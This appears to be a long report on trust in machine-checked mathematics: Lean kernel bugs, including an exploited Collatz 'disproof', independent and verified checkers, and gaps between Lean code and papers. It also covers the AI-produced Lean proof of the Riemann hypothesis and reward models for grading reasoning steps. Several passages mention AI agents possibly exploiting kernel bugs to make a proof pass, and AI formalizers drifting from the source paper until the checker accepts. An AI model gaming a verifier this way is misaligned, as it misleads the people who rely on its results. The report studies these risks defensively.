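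Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, already recommended such caution. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking these with a tool called comparator. But the manual's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the Collatz bug worked even against comparator.

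In ordinary use, the elaborator would have caught the badly formed expression. The disproof bypassed it by using Lean's facilities for writing programs that build proofs, and some people suggested restricting those facilities. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could write the proof files directly, and because Lean is designed so that nobody should have to rely on the elaborator to reject a badly formed expression.

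### The search for more bugs

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found six more mistakes. The release note *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, classifies three of them as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one, and only one of the six could get a false theorem past comparator. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all six.

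Another bug had come to light just before the disproof. The note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, reports that Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's paper on verifying a Lean checker, reports that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. That record may reflect how hard people were looking for bugs as much as the quality of the code.

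In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a second worry from that summer, that an AI agent told to prove something hard might find it easier to exploit a bug. By December, Breitner had not seen an agent do this to Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

The more lasting remedy was to prove that a checker is sound. Breitner first had the AI model Claude write a checker that justified each step in a simpler logic as it ran, but it was too slow for practical use. The next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that the whole program is sound. The soundness proof interprets every type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. `False` becomes the empty set, so if con-leche ever accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members.

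*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche has shipped with Lean since October 2026. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. One command now runs a proof through Lean's own kernel and four others, including nanoda and con-leche. Con-leche is safer than the official kernel and no slower. It checks Mathlib, the 2.5-million-line main library of Lean mathematics, in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

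The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so the argument is somewhat circular, but the proof still provides evidence. For con-leche to be unsound despite its proof, the official kernel would need a fault that this particular proof happened to trigger, and nobody was trying to write such a proof. De Moura is more concerned about the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code and about the software it runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so this kind of error is very unlikely to affect a proof that passes both checkers.

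Size is a harder problem. One Lean repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the present way of running external kernels will not scale that far. By December, developers had submitted 36 checkers to a public collection, and people had used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. Some proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped create, do not need to store proofs. They use a design that goes back to Robin Milner, in which "theorem" is a protected data type and only a few trusted functions can create an object of that type. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that a tactic in such a system is a program that calls those functions, so it can produce a theorem only by legitimate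 steps. In Lean, tactics instead build a term that a checker examines afterwards.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson objects that these stored terms use a lot of memory and have not delivered the benefit people claim for them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

This part of the objection looks weaker now than when Paulson made it, on July 30. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes from the AI-assisted search. Nobody had believed a false theorem because of these mistakes, so Paulson's claim still holds if he meant only false theorems that people had believed. But a second checker is useful if it blocks newly discovered attacks, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected even the Collatz proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives another reason to keep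 stored proofs: people can recheck them later, which matters more now that AI systems write large proofs. For example, con-leche can check a stored proof from 2024, even though con-leche did not exist when the proof was written.

Paulson's other complaint, that Lean's kernel does too much, is harder to answer. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, from which people can construct recursive functions and complicated data types outside the kernel. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make the logic inconsistent. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such data types, and the Collatz bug was in the code for them. Paulson's own system, Isabelle, has had soundness errors too, and he recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have smaller kernels, to people who care most about soundness.

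Breitner's work partly addresses this criticism. While working on the first checker, he built a tool that constructs every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. Others are now trying to simplify the kernel itself.

### Buzzard's four questions

A sound kernel is only one of the things a reader needs. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published advice for people who read that a theorem "was checked in Lean". His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), asks four questions, which apply with particular force to AI-generated code:

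1. Does the statement in the code match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A reader can now answer the fourth question fairly well by running several kernels. Answering the second question is usually routine, but not always. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

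The third question is needed because a file can compile without proving its theorem. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it will compile. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the part that is hard to prove. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can detect both. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows why this is worth checking. A fault in one of Lean's text-handling routines, outside the kernel, let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem receive the blue check marks that Lean's editor puts beside a proved theorem.

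### Four lemmas and a missing theorem

A partial proof of the Grasshopper problem gives an example of a gap. The problem was the least solved at the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad, with an average score of 0.168 out of 7. A grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right. The jumps all have different whole-number lengths and can be made in any order. Mines lie at n − 1 points, but not at the point where the last jump ends. The task is to prove that some order of jumps avoids every mine.

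Suppose the jumps are 1, 2 and 3, with mines at 1 and 3. The grasshopper cannot begin with 1 or 3. If it jumps 2, then 1, it lands on the mine at 3. But the order 2, 3, 1 takes it safely to 2, 5 and 6. Swapping the last two jumps changes only the landing point between them, from 3 to 5.

*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle worked on the general problem for about eight hours. Aristotle's strategy gives each order of jumps a score, the sum of its safe landing points, and considers an order with the highest score. Whenever that order lands on a mine, swapping the jump that reaches the mine with the next jump changes only that landing point. The new point must also be a mine, because a safe point would raise a score that is already the highest possible.

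Aristotle proved four lemmas covering this part of the argument, and the kernel accepted them all. The remaining step was to count the mines and show that the exchanges reveal at least n *different* ones, a contradiction because there are only n − 1. This does not follow from the lemmas, because two exchanges may reveal the same mine, and proving it requires keeping track of all the exchanges together. Aristotle did not prove it, and the proof of the main theorem is just the word `sorry`.

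The four lemmas are correct, but together they do not prove the theorem. In Lean, combining the lemmas is a step that needs its own proof, so the gap has to appear somewhere in the code. A reader who saw the same lemmas in ordinary prose, followed by "a counting argument now completes the proof", might well have accepted it. Lau points out that the code also never shows that the main theorem would follow from a suitable counting lemma, so the kernel has not confirmed that the strategy works either.

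Lau treats the case as an example of a central limitation of AI-assisted formalization, that AI gets the local steps right but fails at the global bookkeeping. This judgment of what AI can do was soon out of date. Lau's paper dates from May 2026, and by early September Anthropic had a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which must have required far more bookkeeping. Lau's point still applies as a warning about how to read a partly finished Lean file.

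### When the code and the paper disagree

A complete Lean proof may still be a different proof from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorizes p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof establishes the claim, but it doesn't confirm that the written proof is correct.

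They then examined OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical prose along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code in detail at two places and found a mismatch at each.

One estimate in the paper concerns how smooth the solution of an auxiliary equation is, and the closest Lean result is weaker. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean result uses m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over frequencies in two dimensions, which converges if its terms shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The paper makes them shrink like the inverse cube, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires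 an extra derivative. The inverse cube is enough for convergence, so the paper's stronger estimate may well be right, but the Lean code does not prove it.

The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound lacks, and the two proofs use different methods. Neither bound follows simply from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object to inferring from this that the paper's proof is correct. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. An AI system that turns a paper into Lean usually keeps revising the code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in that process checks whether the code still follows the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose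 is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result is weak evidence of how difficult a typical paper is to translate.

Readers can disregard the paper if they only want to know whether the theorem is true. But if they want to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in other work, or to learn why the blow-up happens, they are relying on prose that no machine has checked. Human referees need to scrutinize that prose as they would any other paper.

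### What the statement says

All of this assumes that the theorem in the code is the theorem people have in mind. Lean's manual says plainly that Lean cannot tell whether a statement "is the intended statement". Buzzard illustrates the problem with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, which is easy to overlook. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the code needs a condition that a, b and c are positive.

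Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement but will not accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A claim that contains such a subtraction can be provable for reasons unrelated to the intended mathematics.

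Sometimes the code is about the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. He had no reason to think that the other formalizations would fail his four tests, but nobody had yet applied the tests systematically.

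*The Footprint Moved* reports how Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages an AI model writes, checked its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, though two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean and needed easy repairs. AI agents then compared the files with the site's descriptions of them. They found thirteen descriptions that claimed more than the code proved, and flagged twenty more for later attention. The exercise was small and informal, but Lean's kernels could not have found any of the thirteen errors, because they don't check prose descriptions.

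Even a correct formal statement can fail to answer the question people cared about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about a fluid under a smooth outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". Checking the code could not settle the argument over that loophole.

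The Fermat statement takes one line, and a mathematician who knows Lean can see what is wrong with it. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state in Lean, because that library does not yet define some of the concepts involved.

The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the theorem, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The file containing the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions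 of the sporadic groups carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

That is better evidence than it may sound. If the code defined the wrong group in place of one of the 26, the real one would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and a sound kernel would never accept a proof of it. But if a definition were too loose, extra groups would count as on the list. The statement would still be true and provable, but weaker than the classification theorem. To rule that out, someone who knows what the sporadic groups are has to read and understand those 5,600 lines, though they can leave checking the proof to the kernels.

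## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: verified in about a day, not yet understood

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines of definitions that hardly anyone has read carefully. By contrast, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line, which specialists had examined long before anyone could prove it. The difficulty is in understanding the proof. The mathematician who released it on November 20, 2026, could not fully explain its roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and neither could anyone else.

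### The statement

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, zeta of s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and a standard construction extends the function to complex numbers. This sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from a family of "trivial" zeros that are easy to find.

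*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, sets the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the usual estimate is about 3,100 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error here is less than about 92,000, and it gives a similar limit for numbers so large that no computer could count the primes below them.

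In Mathlib's version, if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers begin at zero, so it produces the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. Zeta has no ordinary value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. A number theorist can check all this in a few minutes.

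The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to zeta and are used to study primes in separate classes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

### What Alpöge released

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, but no paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the archive probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. His written versions ran to more than 250,000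 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge could describe the idea he started from, a new method Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a high-order zero at every solution, meaning that the polynomial and its first several derivatives are all zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a zero of order 10 as ten zeros. So if it has a zero of order 10 at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

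The method does not carry over directly because whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge's proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift is meant to imitate one more order of vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts.

The top level of the Lean proof is also easy to follow. Schiller (2026) shows in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that the code derives the hypothesis from the claim that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 1/2. This claim is enough because the nontrivial zeros of zeta are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so any zero to the left of it would have a mirror image to the right.

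In Hamami and Morris's terms, mathematicians therefore had only the root of the plan, the first split and a guiding idea for the rest of the tree. Alpöge warned that, for the parts in which Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

### A day of checking

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, started checking the code the day it was released and logged each result in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, at 19:05 after running for 28 minutes. Con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness, accepted it at 21:19 after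 just over three minutes.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean returned no verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit in five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof. The two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib endorsed it. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers had also written the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. All four of Buzzard's questions had satisfactory answers.

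Four months earlier, a false proof had got past both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda, so acceptance by those two alone would have been weaker evidence. If this proof were wrong, it would also have had to get past several other kernels, including two that come with soundness proofs. A much shorter version makes an undetected error even less likely. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced it with Claude and released it on November 25, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed six kernels the next day. The new version replaced almost all of the code, so a trick that relied on a fault in a kernel would probably not have survived.

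Bastounis and colleagues found that the code and the paper in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release contained different arguments. This could not happen with the Riemann hypothesis proof because, as Torres points out, there was no written proof for the code to differ from.

### From 29,000 hours to 127

Suppose someone reads the code at ten lines a minute, which is quick for formal mathematics.

| Version | Lines | Reading time in hours |
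|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 17,374,215 | about 29,000 |
| Volunteers' consolidated version, November 25 | 14,583,569 | about 24,300 |
| Sernau's readable edition, November 25 | about 300,000 | about 500 |
| Sernau's compact edition, November 25 | about 76,000 | about 127 |

The original would take more than 14 years of full-time work, and the compact edition about three weeks. (The last figure leaves out lines that are not code. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in the compact edition altogether.)

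About two hundred volunteers began by consolidating the original and removing what seemed unnecessary. In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) calculated that 97.2 percent of the lines in the volunteers' definitions and lemmas belong to ones that the main theorems use, directly or indirectly. Deleting all the others would have saved less than 3 percent, even though the proof was extremely roundabout.

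Sernau's team had to write the proof again. Takamatsu and colleagues compared the volunteers' version with the one the Lean community later adopted, which is based on Sernau's readable edition. Of the roughly 26,000 definitions and lemmas in the adopted version, only 47 have a clear counterpart in the volunteers' version. Nine of those are the main theorems and the definitions needed to state them, which had to stay the same. The average definition or lemma is still about 13.6 lines long, but the adopted version has only about 1/33 as many. This suggests that the proof became shorter because the argument was reorganized, although Takamatsu and colleagues matched only text and don't say how much of the mathematics is the same.

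The new version also separates a general library from the part specific to this proof, so a reader can study the library on its own. In the volunteers' version, the main divisions all depend on one another. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) repeats Terence Tao's observation that AI agents write much longer proofs than people would, and rarely work out on their own how to reorganize them to be readable. Sernau's rewrite shows how much people and an AI model can achieve by reorganizing a proof together, though the team has not said publicly who did what.

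Even so, Sernau wrote in the notes to the shorter version that it had passed only machine checks and that "No mathematician has read it through". The 127 hours also covers only reading the lines. Someone could confirm all 76,000 of them and still not understand the proof, like the student who has verified McKay's proof but doesn't know why anyone would count lists.

### The written accounts

Rubinstein wrote the first long account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. It appeared the day after the release, and by November 22 it was a 265-page draft about the original hypothesis. The draft derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them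 outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

The draft therefore explains how the proof ends and what the earlier parts have to supply. The thirteen gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem for anyone who accepts the Lean proof, but the draft's explanation stops at each of them.

Later in November, Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave a much fuller account. It runs to more than 550 pages, follows Sernau's shorter arrangement, and relies on published mathematics rather than the Lean code. The first of the outline's six parts sets up a family of automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts connect. Later parts establish an upper bound on the volume associated with a lattice and a lower bound on a determinant, and the last draws the conclusion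 about primes.

If Liu's account is correct, a specialist can now follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which would be a large step from checking toward understanding. But the description "complete" is Liu's own, and no kernel has checked the prose. The account is more useful to a reader because it is independent of Lean, but for the same reason it still needs human referees, while the theorem itself no longer does in the same way.

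Another proof came into doubt even though people could read it. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

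Many mathematicians want an explanation of the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

### Nielsen's objection

One critic, Nielsen, read the original code from the main theorem downward and concluded that it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis at all. Schiller describes three observations behind this conclusion:

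- The code refers to a geometric condition but defines it as `True`, so that everything satisfies it.
- The geometric object that the code supplies is degenerate, with nothing in it.
- Several equations hold only because the code defines one side as a copy of the other.

Nielsen inferred that the code establishes only that the Riemann hypothesis is equal to itself.

To see why this does not follow, suppose someone adds to the proof that n² + 3n is even a remark that n is "regular", having defined every number as regular. The remark adds nothing, but it doesn't weaken the proof. The proof would go wrong only if a later step took "regular" to mean something more, such as that n is a multiple of 4. Lean's kernel would reject that step because the definition doesn't support it.

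Nielsen anticipated this reply and argued that a kernel's acceptance shows only that the pieces of the term fit together, not that the reasoning is valid. Schiller answers that for a formal proof these are the same thing, because the rules for assembling a term are the rules of deduction. The equation Nielsen mentions is also a different theorem, since anyone can prove that a statement equals itself, even if the statement is false. The kernels accepted a term whose type is the Riemann hypothesis, and such a term proves the hypothesis.

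Schiller also checked the first observation directly. After a build that took 52 hours, two programs traced everything that the main theorem uses, directly or indirectly, and both found the same 1,478,219 items. Nielsen was right that the empty condition is among them. A chain of nine names leads to it from the main theorem. The archive also defines a more substantial geometric condition but never uses it. The code creates a certificate that the empty condition holds and copies it into new certificates in two places. Schiller found no step that extracts information from the certificate.

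Schiller's search would not detect a step that used a certificate by passing it whole to another theorem, so the audit does not show that the certificate could be deleted. Schiller also did not trace the other two observations in the same way, and relied on other people's runs of the independent kernels. Nielsen's inference still fails, because the logical reply applies to all three observations.

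Nielsen's reading resembles a good way of finding errors. If a proof that n² + 3n is always even never uses the fact that 3 is odd, it must be wrong, because the same proof would show that n² + 2n is always even, which is false. This check works because it leads to a false consequence. Nielsen found an unused condition, but no false statement that the same code would prove. To overturn the theorem, a critic would need such a statement or a specific defect, such as a hidden axiom, a mistake in the theorem's statement or a fault that all the kernels share. Reading a few of the 175,187 files could in principle turn up a hidden axiom, but a few steps that look pointless are not a defect of this kind.

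The same observation is more useful to someone who wants to understand the proof. A reader who trusted the names in the code might look for the proof's main idea in that geometric condition, and Nielsen and Schiller have shown that the idea isn't there.

### An answer or a solution

Philosophers and mathematicians have also criticized the proof without doubting the theorem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) set out the case in September, in response to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. It distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping ideas that explained it, but AI has separated them. In De Toffoli and Duede's view, a machine-checked proof that nobody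 understands gives an answer to the question, but a solution has to satisfy both notions.

De Toffoli and Duede apply this to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, and add that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a person can check the proof alone.

This last point seems to count partly in favor of the Lean proof. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun con-leche in a few minutes, whereas only specialists could judge Masullo's 940 pages or Liu's 550. They have to trust software and hardware, but not a number theorist's word. In an earlier paper with Davey, Duede even allowed that a proof from a neural network can give a priori knowledge once a transparent checker has passed it. But the Lean proof does not convey why the theorem is true, so the argument from intelligibility is the stronger of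 the two.

Weatherall and Wolfson deny that formal correctness is what gives a proof its value. They expect a valuable proof to establish something interesting, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does. They also think much of a proof's value comes from the work of producing it, during which people form new definitions and develop new methods. They cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could reveal whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people would no longer have occasion to invent those methods.

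Alpöge's archive is more than an oracle's "yes" because the methods are somewhere in the code, and people can still recover them, as Rubinstein and Liu have begun to do. But Weatherall and Wolfson value the work of searching for a proof, and Rubinstein and Liu are working backward from a finished one. It is an open question whether explaining an existing proof produces as many new ideas as searching for an unknown one.

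Tao is more concerned with whether enough people will do that work. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, August 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally it enters the textbooks in its best form. Mathematicians could once judge progress on the whole sequence by the first stage, because the stages usually advanced together. AI speeds up the first two much more than the last two, and Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". The essay warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

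Better writing by AI would help, but Tao thinks it could also hide the signs of difficulty that readers most need. Human authors usually leave such signs, like an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. A very polished text may make routine and hard steps look equally easy. Tao has also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a proof nobody can properly explain should count as incomplete even if a machine has verified it.

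In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results, all released on the same day as his ranking, by how well people had digested them. The proof about the Euler equations came first because people could read it. The new Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. Alpöge's release, the Riemann proof, came last. Tao expected that people would take some time to digest it, but noted that it at least had a human author who could help.

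The reply is that the theorem is established and the explanation can come later. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers took this view of the Navier–Stokes proof, saying that understanding used to come before the proof and would now come a few weeks after it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind went further and welcomed AI's power to confirm useful truths whether or not people can understand them. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, argues that once people have fixed a proof's formal statement, peer review is no longer needed to check the proof. He thinks human judgment is still needed to choose the statement and, afterwards, to work out why it is true. He had tried to prove a well-known conjecture about magic squares and found the gap in his argument only when he formalized it in Lean.

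The reply is right about the theorem. Many results in number theory have the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and people can now drop the "if" wherever the version for Dirichlet L-functions is enough. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if that version holds. According to a later calculation by Eric Bach, a 300-digit number needs fewer than a million rounds of the test. Someone who runs it needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but doesn't need to understand theta lifts.

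It is harder to say whether an explanation will follow. The four-color theorem is a discouraging precedent, since Thomassen is still looking for a proof without a computer fifty years later. The Riemann proof looks more promising because it draws on theories that specialists already understand, and because it became more than a hundred times shorter within a week. The first paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction also appeared only nine days after the announcement. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, its three authors used AI models mostly to decipher what OpenAI's paper stated. They extracted the main properties of the solutions, which is useful but doesn't explain why the construction works.

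To extend Alpöge's method to other L-functions, a mathematician needs to know which parts of the argument depend on special features of Dirichlet's functions and which would work more widely. The certificate alone is of little use for this, and the kernels don't help. The best places to start looking are Liu's 550 pages and Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses.

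## Process supervision: grading each step of a model's reasoning

Language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which no kernel can check. To check it step by step, developers usually train a second language model to grade each step. They use the grades to choose among several solutions or to train the first model further. Grading the steps is called *process supervision*, while *outcome supervision* judges only the final result, for example by comparing a number with an answer key.

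The grading model is called a *reward model* because its grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A *process reward model* grades each step, while an *outcome reward model* is trained on final results and gives the whole solution one grade.

### From step labels to a score

The best-known recipe comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who worked at OpenAI.

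1. A language model writes solutions to mathematics problems, one step per line.
2. People label each step. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is correct but makes none, and a negative one is wrong or unreasonable. The labelers stop at the first negative step.
3. The reward model reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and learns to predict the label that people gave that step.
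4. On a new solution, the predicted probability that a step is correct becomes its score. A simple rule then combines the scores.

One rule multiplies the scores to estimate the chance that every step is right. Another takes the lowest score, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The two rules can disagree. Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers this problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so what is the numerator? Here are two solutions, with invented scores.

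| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraction is 2k/5k for some k | 0.90 | The fraction is x/(3x − 7) | 0.99 |
| 2 | So 5k = 3(2k) − 7 | 0.90 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | So 5k = 6k − 7 | 0.90 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.99 |
| 4 | So k = 7 | 0.90 | So 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.80 |
| 5 | The numerator is 2k = 14 | 0.90 | The numerator is x = 7 | 0.99 |
| Product | | 0.59 | | 0.77 |
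| Minimum | | 0.90 | | 0.80 |

The product ranks B higher, but B is wrong because step 4 miscalculates 2 × 7, which is 14. The minimum ranks A higher, which is right, but it is not the better rule in general. If A had five separate one-in-ten chances of error, 0.59 would be the correct estimate. If the grader's five doubts about A were all the same doubt, say about an unfamiliar method, the steps would either all be right or all be wrong, and the correct estimate would be 0.90. The product also penalizes long solutions. The choice of rule made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. Their grader picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of test problems using the product and 77.6 percent using the minimum.

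### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The team counted wrong final answers and had people look for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

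| How the model learned, and how the team chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewarded for final answers; outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarded by an outcome reward model; same kind of model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
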